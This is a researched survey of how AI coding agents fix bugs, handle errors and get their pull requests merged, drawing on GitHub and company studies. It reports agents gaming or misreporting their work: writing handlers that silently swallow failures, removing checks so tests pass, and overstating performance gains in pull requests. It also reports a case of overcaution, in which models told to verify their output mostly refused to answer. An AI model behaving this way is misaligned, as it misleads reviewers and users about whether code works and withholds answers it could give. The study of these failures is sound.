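Results on other insecure code are much better. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* compares experiments from October 2024 and September 2025 and reports that the combined rates for finding and repairing weaknesses rose from about 50% to between 75% and 80%. The type of flaw also matters. In CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, a vice president at the security company Veracode says automation can easily fix SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form. Cross-site scripting, which plants hostile code in a web page, can be exploited in several ways, and fixing it often requires human help or more context. CyberScoop notes that 1Password did not test the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI promote for security work. 1Password acknowledges that its cost limits and default settings may have held the agents back.

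The study still matters for debugging in general, because the few long episodes took up most of the time in the live-streamed sessions described earlier.

### Fixing the wrong place, or the right place badly

Sonwane and colleagues sorted the failures of SWE-agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and now dated model. The most common failure was a patch whose logic did not correctly fix the bug. The next most common was failing to find the right code, followed by a garbled command that made the agent submit whatever it had so far.

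The paper's categories for wrong patches help separate these problems. A wrong-layer fix changes the wrong component, often the one where the symptom appears. In the shop example, this would be correcting addresses in the warehouse by hand while the app kept showing its false message. Other patches change the right component but repair it badly. A partial fix corrects one path and leaves an equivalent one broken, as in the largest group of failures in FLAWED. Some patches remove a safety check, which can hide an error from the tests because nothing reports it any more. Others break on unusual values such as empty text.

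In a sample of 100 wrong Python patches, many changed the wrong layer, but the most common fault was making more changes than the bug needed. The patches came from small, weak models and were classified by a language model, so the proportions are weak evidence about current agents. The categories are still useful to a reviewer, because a partial fix may need only a few more lines, while a patch in the wrong layer usually means starting the diagnosis again.

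### Which bugs agents repair well

OmniCode's success rates differ sharply by language. The best model fixed 68.9% of the Python bugs, while the best results for Java and C++ were 31.2% and 19.6%. Much of that gap may come from the size of the repairs. Sonwane and colleagues score the size of a fix by adding the number of files changed, the number of separate blocks changed and a tenth of the number of lines changed. A fix that changes 20 lines in two places in one file scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average size of the correct human fix was:

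| Language | Bugs the agent fixed | Bugs it did not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.3 | 11.0 |
| Java | 5.9 | 21.7 |
| C++ | 11.6 | 50.7 |

The $2 budget explains some of this, since the model often ran out of money on Java and C++ before submitting anything. But the size of the change seems to matter even for the strongest current models. The reference solutions in FrontierCode 2.0 change 89% more lines than those in the previous version, and every model that Cognition lists for both versions scored lower on the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3, a weaker open model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The grading also became stricter, so size cannot account for the whole drop.

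Agents do best when a script can reproduce the bug, the bug has one cause in one place, and the right behaviour is obvious. The memory leak in curl's Kerberos code is a good example. Agents do worse when the same mistake occurs in several places, when the bug report is wrong about the cause, or when the tests do not cover the behaviour that matters.

Ignored errors are easy to repair in some ways and hard in others. The missing check is often only a line or two, and simulating the failure will reproduce the bug, but the agent still has to work out which response to the error suits the caller.

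## Do agents handle errors well, or hide them?

Agents fix ignored errors in existing code, but they also write new code that hides failures, probably somewhat more often than people do. The studies comparing the two are recent, and all rely on guesses about which code a person wrote. There are several explanations for why agents might hide failures more often, but little direct evidence for any of them.

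### Broad handlers in 300,000 commits

A failed operation in Python or JavaScript usually raises an exception, a signal that stops the program unless a handler, such as the `catch` block in the shop's app, deals with it. Careful programmers write handlers that catch only the failures they expect, because a handler that catches everything treats a brief network fault and a mistake in the code the same way.

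*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that broad exception handling was the most common problem in AI-written code. The study covered about 302,600 commits (saved changes to a project's code) from 6,299 public GitHub projects. Each commit carried a trace of one of five AI tools, such as a co-author credit for Claude or GitHub Copilot. The researchers ran conventional code analysers on each file before and after the change, and attributed a problem to the AI only if it was new and was on a line the commit had changed.

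The analysers reported 484,366 new problems, of which 41,374 (8.5%) were broad exception handlers. All of these handlers were in Python code, where they made up 14.9% of the problems. The count therefore leaves out empty `catch` blocks in JavaScript, like the one in the shop's app.

A broad handler does not always swallow the error, because it may still log or report it. This one does. Claude Code wrote it for ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages:

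```
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

In Python, `pass` means "do nothing", so if the file is missing or damaged, the program continues without its data. The project fixed the handler within hours. According to its title, the commit responded to review comments from cubic-dev-ai, an AI code reviewer, so one AI tool apparently caught error-hiding code that another had written.

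Of the 464,900 problems that Liu and colleagues could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project, as were 22.8% of those more than nine months old. The true share may be a little higher, because a problem counted as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file. Liu and colleagues give no separate figure for broad handlers.

The AI commits also fixed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). Code smells are patterns, such as broad error handling, that may work but make code hard to maintain. Two of the researchers checked 99 of the reported problems by hand and found that about one in seven was a false alarm. The researchers did not compare the commits with human code, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, which would make a supposedly human sample unreliable.

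### Does human code hide fewer errors?

Parris (2026) made the comparison anyway in *AIRA*. AIRA is a free scanner that Parris wrote to find code that hides its own failures. Thirteen of its 15 checks are automatic. A typical target is a function that tries to save data, fails, logs a warning and still returns "ok". Parris contrasts this with a function that raises an error, so the caller knows the save failed.

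The main test used 955 files from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents wrote on GitHub, and 955 files from pull requests with no sign of AI use. Parris matched the two groups by programming language and file size, and took at most four human files from any project.

| Result | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings per file, all languages | 0.435 | 0.242 |
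| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| Failed checks for suppressed exceptions (total) | 263 | 185 |
| Failed checks for unsupervised background tasks (total) | 80 | 96 |

The AI files had 1.8 times as many serious findings and about 40% more failures on the exception check. The human files did worse on background tasks, and several other checks were about even, so the scanner was not just flagging everything in AI code.

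The results vary considerably with the choice of files. In a pilot with 300 files per group, the two groups were level in Python. The human group looked worse in TypeScript until Parris found that a single file had produced 22 of its 32 serious findings. The pilot's human files came from projects with no commits since January 2022, so they almost certainly contained little AI code. The overall gap in the pilot was smaller, at 1.3 times, but its human files came from only 21 projects.

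Parris also doesn't say how many handlers the files contained. If agents write more handlers than people do, they will leave more bad ones even if the proportion of bad handlers is the same. The scanner's severity ratings are rules of thumb, as Parris acknowledges, since continuing after a failure is sometimes right.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, reports a similar gap, but two accounts of its figures contradict each other. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. Gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI group, which often left out checks for missing values and other safeguards. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* (2026), a post sponsored by CodeRabbit and written in its voice, instead says that AI pull requests were "almost twice as likely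 to check for errors and exceptions".

The post puts that sentence in a list of alarming problems with AI code, so it is almost certainly a slip. Help Net Security's summary of the same report, *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, also reports the gaps nearly doubling. CodeRabbit's original finding is more reliable, but it still calls for some caution. The company has a product to sell, and it counts problems per pull request, so the figure would also rise if the AI pull requests were bigger.

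Both comparisons count code as human-written if it carries no trace of AI. Some of that code must be AI-assisted, which would normally make the measured gap too small. The comparisons also cover different faults. CodeRabbit mostly describes missing checks, as in the first version of the shop's address function, while Parris's exception check looks for handlers that suppress the failure, as in the version with the empty `catch`.

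### Same tests, different failures

Rewriting a function can also change how it fails without anyone noticing. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the bodies of working functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them from a description. They kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests. An agent then tried to fix a real bug or add a feature in the same code, once starting from the human function and once from the agent's. The experiment used 1,377 tasks and four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

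Agents usually did worse when they built on agent code. The largest drop was on SWE-Bench Pro, where the share of tasks GLM 4.7 solved fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. On bug fixes alone, the average drop was about 4 percentage points, and GPT-5 had no drop.

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which starting point would lead to a solution in the 405 cases where only one did. Standard measures of the rewritten code's complexity predicted almost nothing. The clearest predictor was a change in how the agent's function checked its inputs or signalled errors. With such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to a solution were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, a human function might raise an error over a missing value where the agent's function substitutes an empty one and carries on. In the shop, the human's function would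 stop an order without an address at checkout, while the agent's would let it reach the warehouse with a blank label.

This accounts for a minority of the failures. The researchers had a language model examine 262 cases in which only the human starting point worked and the agent's function differed from the original in more than style. The model traced the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%). The cause of most of the others was not identified.

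The category also includes checks that agents added. An agent may add a sensible check that the human author left out and still break a later change that depended on the old behaviour. So the result shows that agents change error behaviour in ways the tests don't detect, but not that they always make it worse.

### Why might agents hide errors?

Models may be copying patterns from their training data. Stack Overflow's sponsored post points to training on large amounts of open-source code. Tutorials are another plausible source, because they often leave out error handling to keep the examples short. Copying explains missing checks well, but it is a weaker explanation for agents writing more bad handlers than people do, because copying ordinary code should make them about as careless as the people who wrote it.

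Another explanation is that training rewards models for passing tests. At least some models are trained this way. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent with the largest reward reserved for changes that pass every test and smaller rewards for passing some of them. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends basing rewards for code generation on running the code wherever a reliable test exists.

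Whether these rewards encourage swallowed errors depends on the tests. Code that swallows an error will fail a test that expects the error to appear. If no test reaches the failure path, swallowing the error doesn't lower the reward, and the rewrites in Patel and colleagues' experiment show that ordinary tests can allow this.

Parris blames human ratings instead. Raters probably penalise a crash more than a poor result, so training on their ratings may favour code that keeps running even when something has gone wrong. The surplus of suppressed exceptions fits this idea. But a general habit of hiding failure should also have shown up in AIRA's checks for overconfident output and scattered fallbacks, where the AI and human files were about level.

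A direct test would compare the same model on the same programming tasks before and after training on human feedback. Parris leaves this for future work. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Patel and colleagues attempted it, because they studied finished code, not how the models learned to write it. All three explanations could be partly right.

### Can a model choose the right handler?

Some researchers have tried to teach models to write better handlers. Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CATCHALL*, began with a weakness of plain prompting, which is that the model sees a few lines of code and not the rest of the project. The failure may start several calls away in another file. Their system, CatchAll, works in stages:

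1. It looks up which exceptions each operation in the code has tended to raise in thousands of other projects.
2. It traces the calls between functions to see where a failure could come from.
3. It predicts the most likely type of exception.
4. It finds 20 similar handlers from other projects and extracts a common pattern.
5. It fills in that pattern with the details of the code at hand.

The researchers tested CatchAll on 100 handlers from four Android apps written in Java, each with tests that trigger the failure. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, 29% of CatchAll's handlers passed, compared with 13% for plain prompting and 25% for the best competing method, which also draws on the wider project. When the researchers removed the list of which operations raise which exceptions, CatchAll's pass rate fell to 9%.

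They also measured whether each handler did the same kind of thing as the developer's own, such as logging the failure, retrying or passing the error on. CatchAll scored 60.1% and plain prompting 46.8%. One rival method mostly caught errors and raised them again, and its handlers passed only 9% of the tests. Passing every error up to the caller doesn't hide it, but it's the wrong choice where the app is supposed to recover.

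Today's agents would probably score higher. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of these systems could run the tests and try again, as current agents can.

Agents do better at recording errors. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) also used AIDev, comparing 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 established projects. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 58.4% of the projects that had any logging changes. But their use of error-level messages and their placement of log lines inside `try` and `catch` blocks were each similar to people's in just over half of the projects. Agents differed more from people in routine progress messages and in logging inside loops.

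Asking for more logging had little effect. Only 61 of the 1,308 agent pull requests with visible instructions included any about logging. When the request was in the task description, agents failed to comply in 10 of 15 cases, the 67% failure rate that Ouatiti and colleagues emphasise. When it was in general project files, agents complied in 3 of 36 cases, though some may never have received those files. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to agents' logging, mostly by changing the code themselves rather than asking for a correction in review, and a count of merged fixes leaves out this work.

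### Agents that miss their own failures

An agent also has to notice when its own commands fail, sometimes without warning. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes an agent trying to fix a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The agent ran a command to edit the code, but the command's search text did not match anything in the file. The file stayed the same, yet the command reported success. The agent concluded that its idea had been wrong and switched to a worse fix.

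In other cases the agent does get an error message. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) covers about 42,900 sessions in which developers at Meta worked with a coding agent. A language model, prompted with examples of real user complaints, flagged 14% of the sessions for tool call failures, which include badly formed commands, calls to tools that don't exist and cases where the agent ignored a failure and carried on. The researchers don't count ignored failures separately, so 14% is closer to an upper limit on the share of sessions with ignored failures than an estimate of it. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, with tool call failure rates of 11.1% and 11.0%.

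Meta built a system called Wink to correct agents' mistakes. A separate model reads the session at intervals and, if it detects a problem, inserts a reminder telling the agent what to do differently. Another language model judged that 91.6% of 2,604 sessions got back on track after a single reminder about a failed tool call. Some would have recovered anyway, but Meta also ran Wink on a random half of its traffic for 15 days, and tool call failures fell by a statistically significant amount.

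Agents struggle most when a service returns bad data without reporting an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of the runs with such a fault. Telling the models to check for themselves cut wrong answers to 4.5%, but accuracy on fault-free runs fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. An automatic check in the software that runs the agent kept wrong answers to at most 1.4% under faults, with 98.1% accuracy on fault-free runs.

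### How a reviewer can tell a fix from a swallowed error

According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, agent code is risky partly because it looks clean and passes the tests, which makes it easy to approve. In the shop's address function, for example, the version with the empty `catch` has a status check, a `try` and a `catch`, so at a glance it seems to handle errors much better than the original, which has none of them.

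A reviewer can get past appearances by following one failure from the line where it happens to what the customer sees. Simple tests do the same job:

| Test | No check | Empty `catch` | Retry and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the connection: does the function finish without an unhandled error? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reply with error 504: does the app avoid saying "Address saved"? | No | No | Yes |
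| Cut the connection: does the app tell the customer that the save failed? | No | No | Yes |

If the project had only the first test, the empty `catch` would look like a successful fix. The other tests expose it because they check what the customer is told. An agent's pull request for an ignored error should therefore include a test that causes the failure and checks the response.

If the reviewer objects to the empty `catch` and the agent adds a line that logs the error, the code would pass many automatic checks for empty handlers, but the customer would still see "Address saved". By Yuan and colleagues' definition, this is still an ignored error. To fix it, the code has to show the success message only if the save worked.

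Fixing a line of code can also leave its ignored errors in place. Liu and colleagues give an example from hysteria2, a network tool, in which Copilot wrote a command in a form that could let an attacker run other commands. A later fix, also made with Copilot's help, removed that risk, but both versions discard the command's error messages and don't check whether it succeeded. A reviewer would have to find out whether this is harmless, as it may be if the command only stops a service that might not be running.

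Finally, the reviewer has to look at the code that calls the function, because reporting a failure that used to stay hidden changes what the callers receive. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a working agent system, describes a new retry function that correctly passed failures on to its callers. Twenty scripts that used it were set to stop at the first error, so they began to quit halfway through without a message, which was a worse silent failure than the one the function had fixed.

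## How many agent-written fixes do open-source maintainers accept?

In the largest study, open-source projects merged 65% of the bug fixes that agents submitted, or 71% of those that had received a decision. Both figures average over agents with very different results. They are also weak evidence of the fixes' quality, because the person who merged a fix had often asked an agent to write it.

### Where the figures come from

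Nearly all the research uses AIDev, the collection of agent pull requests that Parris also used. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 requests from five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 GitHub projects. Most acceptance studies use a subset of 33,596 requests to 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark by a GitHub user). Li and colleagues also collected comments, reviews and code changes for these projects.

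The data end on 1 August 2025, so the agents ran on models that are now more than a year old. Researchers identify agents by traces such as a branch name that begins with "codex/", so unmarked agent code again counts as human. A language model classified each request as a bug fix, a new feature or something else. Even so, new studies still use the dataset, including *VeeReview* (October 2026), which takes its sample from AIDev.

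### 8,106 bug fixes

Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, checked the outcome of all 8,106 pull requests labelled as bug fixes in the smaller set. The last column and last row of this table are calculated from their counts.

| Agent | Fixes | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open | Merged, share of all | Merged, share of decided |
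|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 4,338 | 3,539 | 616 | 183 | 81.6% | 85.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,993 | 845 | 713 | 435 | 42.4% | 54.2% |
| Devin | 1,249 | 536 | 675 | 38 | 42.9% | 44.3% |
| Cursor | 411 | 281 | 84 | 46 | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Claude Code | 115 | 66 | 25 | 24 | 57.4% | 72.5% |
| All five | 8,106 | 5,267 | 2,113 | 726 | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| All except Codex | 3,768 | 1,728 | 1,497 | 543 | 45.9% | 53.6% |

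Codex wrote more than half of the fixes, so the overall rate mostly reflects how often projects merged Codex's fixes. Projects merged 45.9% of all the fixes from the other agents. Whether the rate includes open requests matters most for Copilot, because more than a fifth of its requests were still open when the data ended.

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) reports that projects rejected 46.41% of agent fixes, compared with Alam and colleagues' 26.1%. The underlying counts are the same, but the higher rate excludes open requests and Codex fixes. Abujadallah and colleagues left out Codex because its label does not show how much of a change the agent wrote. That leaves 1,497 rejections among 3,225 decided fixes, which matches the 53.6% acceptance rate in the table.

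Merge rates differ between agents partly because of who opens the pull request. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Merged, Not Measured* that a request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code comes from the account of the developer who ran the agent, and that developer can usually merge it. Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, so someone else has to merge their requests. When Alam and colleagues' counts are grouped this way, 84% of decided fixes from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were merged, compared with 50% from Copilot and Devin. Developers who open requests themselves may also discard an agent's bad attempts first, which would keep those failures out of the dataset.

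### Are bug fixes harder to get merged than other changes?

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compared types of work across all 33,596 pull requests. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes and 79% of CI changes, but only 64% of bug fixes, the second-lowest rate of any type, and 55% of performance improvements.

The ranking partly reflects which agents did which work. These are the shares merged, out of all requests including open ones:

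| Agent | New features | Bug fixes | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 81% | 82% | 92% |
| Cursor | 60% | 68% | 74% |
| Claude Code | 57% | 57% | 75% |
| Devin | 54% | 43% | 71% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38% | 42% | 61% |

For every agent except Devin, projects merged bug fixes at least as often as new features. Overall, though, they merged features more often, about 71% of the time, because Codex wrote 69% of the feature pull requests but only 54% of the fixes. Projects merged documentation changes more often than bug fixes for all five agents, so the mix of agents doesn't explain that difference. This is unsurprising, since a documentation change can't break the program.

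Ehsani and colleagues also found that unmerged pull requests tended to change more lines and files. In their statistical model, each additional failed CI check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

### Why projects closed the other fixes

Alam and colleagues read a random sample of 326 of the 2,113 fixes that projects had closed without merging, and gave each one main reason:

| Main reason | Fixes | Share |
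|---|---|---|
| Another pull request had already solved the problem | 72 | 22.1% |
| Tests failed | 59 | 18.1% |
| The fix was wrong or incomplete | 50 | 15.3% |
| Nothing happened for a long time | 30 | 9.2% |
| The bug was unimportant or out of date | 26 | 8.0% |
| Review began but never finished | 18 | 5.5% |
| Maintainers turned down the revised version | 16 | 4.9% |
| Nobody reviewed it | 15 | 4.6% |
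| No explanation | 13 | 4.0% |
| The change could not be deployed | 10 | 3.1% |
| The program would not build | 7 | 2.1% |
| Other | 10 | 3.1% |

In the most common case, someone fixed the bug without using the agent's request. Failed tests, wrong fixes, and build and deployment failures accounted for 126 requests, or 39% of the sample. If the sample is typical, projects closed about 820 agent fixes for technical faults, or 11% of all fixes that got a decision. This failure rate is much lower than the merge rate suggests, but it doesn't include faults in merged fixes.

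The reasons fixes went unmerged differ by agent. Codex accounted for 50 of the 59 fixes with failing tests, and Copilot for 47 of the 72 that another pull request had made unnecessary. Devin accounted for 27 of the 30 inactive ones, partly because it closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity, which contributes to a low merge rate.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, similarly classified 353 rejected pull requests of all types from projects with at least 500 stars. Clear agent failures accounted for 35.7% of the rejections, close to the 39% for bug fixes. Another 31.2% were related to the project's workflow, such as duplicates and inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

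Abujadallah and colleagues found fewer technical faults than Alam and colleagues. They read 306 rejected fixes and attributed 53 (17%) to a bad implementation, failing CI or a change that broke something else. In another 26, the agent or its provider had failed, for example when Devin became unreachable mid-job. Most of the difference is probably because their sample has no Codex fixes. Without Codex, technical faults account for roughly a fifth of closures in Alam and colleagues' data, although their counts by agent do not quite add up to their totals.

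The two teams disagree more about how often a rejection has a visible reason. Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason for 151 of their 306 rejections (49.3%), whereas Alam and colleagues left only 4.0% unexplained, even though both samples came from largely the same pull requests. Alam and colleagues also looked for other pull requests that had solved the same problem, which would explain some closures that seem to have no reason in the discussion. Their percentages may still involve some guesswork.

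Human contributors often get no feedback on rejected pull requests either. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, inspected 109 rejected requests from each of the five agents and 109 from people. Projects had given no feedback on 69.0% of the agents' requests and 62.4% of the people's.

Rejected fixes also take up time. When Abujadallah and colleagues attributed rejections to the implementation, the fixes changed a median of 103 lines, and someone may have had to read every changed line before finding that the fix was no good.

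### How do people's own requests compare?

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-matched comparison. It pairs each of 567 Claude Code pull requests, submitted to 157 projects in the first two months after the tool's release in February 2025, with one that the same developer made to the same project without AI. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others, leaving 92 and 51 unmerged.

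Developers merged 54.9% of the accepted Claude Code pull requests without changing them, compared with 58.5% of the others. The median time to merge was 1.23 hours for the Claude Code pull requests and 1.04 hours for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In AIDev, projects also merged requests from most agents less often than those labelled as human. Nakashima and colleagues found that projects merged 82.6% of the decided requests labelled as human, compared with 74.6% for Cursor, 71.3% for Claude Code, 55.5% for Devin and 55.0% for Copilot. Codex had a higher rate, at 85.8%. This comparison is looser because the requests came from different people. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) also had to remove 1,044 requests from AIDev's human group because bots or agents had made them.

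Neither comparison separates bug fixes from other work, but bug fixes made up about 31% of the merged requests that Watanabe and colleagues classified in each group. A gap of about seven points is therefore a reasonable guess for an experienced contributor using an early version of Claude Code. There is no equally good estimate for the other agents.

### Does a merge mean that somebody reviewed the fix?

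Duma and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 33,596 agent requests had no reviews and another 22.7% were reviewed only by AI tools. A person took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

Those numbers are alarming until the same count is made for human contributors. The last two columns cover only projects that had both kinds of request:

| | All agent requests (33,596) | Agent requests, shared projects (9,616) | Human requests, shared projects (5,574) |
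|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In projects with both agent and human requests, a person reviewed the two about equally often. The high overall figure comes from the other projects, where about 74% of agent requests had no review. Even in the shared projects, about a quarter of the human comments on agent requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a demand to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2% of those on human requests. Duma and colleagues' category for the remaining comments is also generous, because it includes comments that say only "thanks".

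A fix with no recorded review may still have been checked, because a developer who reads the agent's change on screen and then merges it leaves no record of having read it. But Qi and colleagues' study of performance fixes, which are changes meant to make a program faster or less wasteful, suggests that some of these checks were very brief. Developers merged their own agent's work in 81% of the merged Codex fixes, 84% of those from Claude Code and 95% of those from Cursor. Of the 306 self-merged fixes in all, developers merged 209 within an hour, and 97% of those have no written comment from anyone.

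One of them was in wavesurfer.js, a program that draws sound waves in a browser. Its spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in a recording, recalculated all its data whenever the user zoomed. Codex wrote a 19-line fix meant to store the data for reuse, and the project's owner merged it four minutes later. The new code checks whether the stored data belong to the current recording, but it never saves which recording they came from, so the check fails and the program still recalculates everything.

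Having more reviewers doesn't seem to change the merge rate much. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. A single developer did all the reviewing and correcting in 78.9% of them. Projects merged 81.2% of requests with one reviewer and 80.3% of those with several people involved. Bug fixes were the most common type in the latter group, so fixes may get more scrutiny than new features.

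### Did the merged performance fixes work?

Qi and colleagues identified 1,262 performance fixes written by six agents up to October 2025. Projects merged 57% of the 1,105 that had received a decision. No reason was given for 61% of the rejections.

The researchers then ran some of the fixes themselves. They chose 30 merged fixes that had also changed a test, and timed each program before and after the change:

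- 18 delivered a real improvement, and one as large as promised where the request had given a figure.
- 3 were faster, but by less than the request had claimed.
- 9 showed no significant gain or made the program slower.

In 14 of the 30, the program also behaved differently on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were practical to rebuild and time, so 60% is not an estimate for all merged performance fixes. Still, 12 of the 30 accepted fixes fell short.

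Rejected fixes also did badly when tested. Of 23 whose pull requests reported a measured improvement, only 6 reproduced it fully, 4 partly and 13 not at all. This test was rougher, with only three runs per version, so the two groups should not be compared directly. Still, the results suggest that maintainers had good reasons for many of the rejections they did not explain.

A reviewer can sometimes expose such a claim with one question. Copilot proposed storing some frequently used values in a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim, and a reviewer asked what this would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the project closed the request four hours after it was opened. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 13 of the 480 rejected requests.

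The history between a project and an agent predicted acceptance much better than the characteristics of the fix did. Projects accepted about a third of fixes from agents with little or no record of merged work there, and the rate reached 70% for agents with a longer record. Projects that had merged few of their earlier agent requests accepted 33% of new performance fixes, against 84% for those that had merged most of them. Tests, attached measurements and the type of inefficiency made no detectable difference. An agent's good record may reflect good work or a skilled developer directing it, but if maintainers had been judging each fix on its evidence, the tests and measurements should have affected acceptance.

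### Is acceptance changing with newer agents?

There are no comparable merge rates for agents released in 2026, and the most recent counts end in late 2025. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 decided agent requests of all types in popular Python projects, up to 20 November 2025. Projects merged 7,293 of them, or 77%. The researchers divided each project's period of agent use into quarters and found fairly stable merge rates from the first to the last. The monthly rate for performance fixes also stayed between 53% and 69% from May 2025 onwards. Neither result shows a steady improvement, but both cover a short period, and the agents changed a great deal afterwards.

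Review habits may have changed more. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked agent-written pull requests on GitHub into early 2026, using a different dataset, Agents in the Wild. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the level for human-written requests, about 14%.

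That is the best sign so far that merging has come to involve more checking, but the result depends on whether the developer who started an agent counts as an independent reviewer. If so, agents' requests get more independent review than people's, and if not, they get less. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% of human requests examined only by their author. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time.

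Closer review would take more of maintainers' time. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code.

### Fixes for ignored errors

No published study appears to give a merge rate for fixes to error handling, let alone for fixes to ignored errors. The datasets use one label for all bug fixes, and nobody seems to have divided them into types.

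The nearest evidence is a merged request to Mattermost, a workplace messaging program, that Watanabe and colleagues describe in the Claude Code study. Mattermost's code had been ignoring errors from web requests, much like the first version of the shop's address function. The change dealt with those errors and extended the project's use of a linter, a tool that scans code for common mistakes. It shows that a large project accepted an agent-assisted fix of this kind. Watanabe and colleagues present it as a demonstration of how AI can accelerate debugging, but it is a single example, and they did not measure how long the debugging took or would have taken without Claude Code.

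The same study has evidence of the opposite problem. Developers revised 214 of the 475 merged Claude Code requests before merging them, and 102 of those revisions fixed bugs. Watanabe and colleagues write that these fixes typically improved error handling, but don't count how many did. Both of their examples come from qlty, a tool that checks code quality. In one, the agent's code ran several tasks at once, and a fatal error in one task did not immediately reach the rest of the program. In the other, the code only printed a warning when a file operation failed, and a developer changed it to stop the program because continuing might have damaged data.

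Both agent versions might have passed a test of normal use, and both required someone to decide how serious the failure was. The Mattermost fix may have been easier to accept because a linter can flag an unchecked error, so the reviewer can confirm the problem without relying on the agent. The curl team's merged fixes are more numerous, but most are for bugs that AI tools found rather than changes that agents submitted, so they don't supply the missing rate. Until somebody counts these fixes separately, the 71% for decided bug fixes is the closest available figure, and the error-handling repairs in the Claude Code requests are a reason to treat it with caution.

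## How many fixes do engineers accept when companies run repair agents?

In the two company deployments with the fullest published counts, engineers at Google applied about 10% of the fixes an agent posted, and engineers at Meta merged about 25%. Open-source projects merged 71% of the agent-written bug fixes that they had either merged or rejected, but the person who merged a fix had often asked an agent to write it. The agents at Google and Meta start automatically when a test fails, so engineers receive fixes that nobody requested.

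### How FlowAgent works

Google's FlowAgent repairs failing tests in changes that developers have not yet merged. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Developers in the Flow*, describe the system and its first months of use. When a Google developer prepares a change, the company's CI system runs every test that depends on the changed code. A failure starts FlowAgent automatically unless one of several filters rules the change out. The filters skip:

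- changes that do not compile, or that automated tools wrote
- tests that were already failing, or that fail at random
- changes that the developer has edited since the failure
- images and certain other file types
- changes of more than 100 files or 1,000 lines

The agent runs on a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro trained on the company's code. It receives the test log and the developer's changes, then edits and retests in the generate-and-validate loop described earlier. It can make up to 100 tool calls, such as searches, edits and test runs, and work for up to 30 minutes.

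A second filter checks the fixes that pass the final tests and discards any for which the developer has edited or merged the change in the meantime. The rest appear beside the failure notice on Google's code review page, each with a short explanation of the cause. The developer can preview and apply a fix there or in Cider, Google's code editor.

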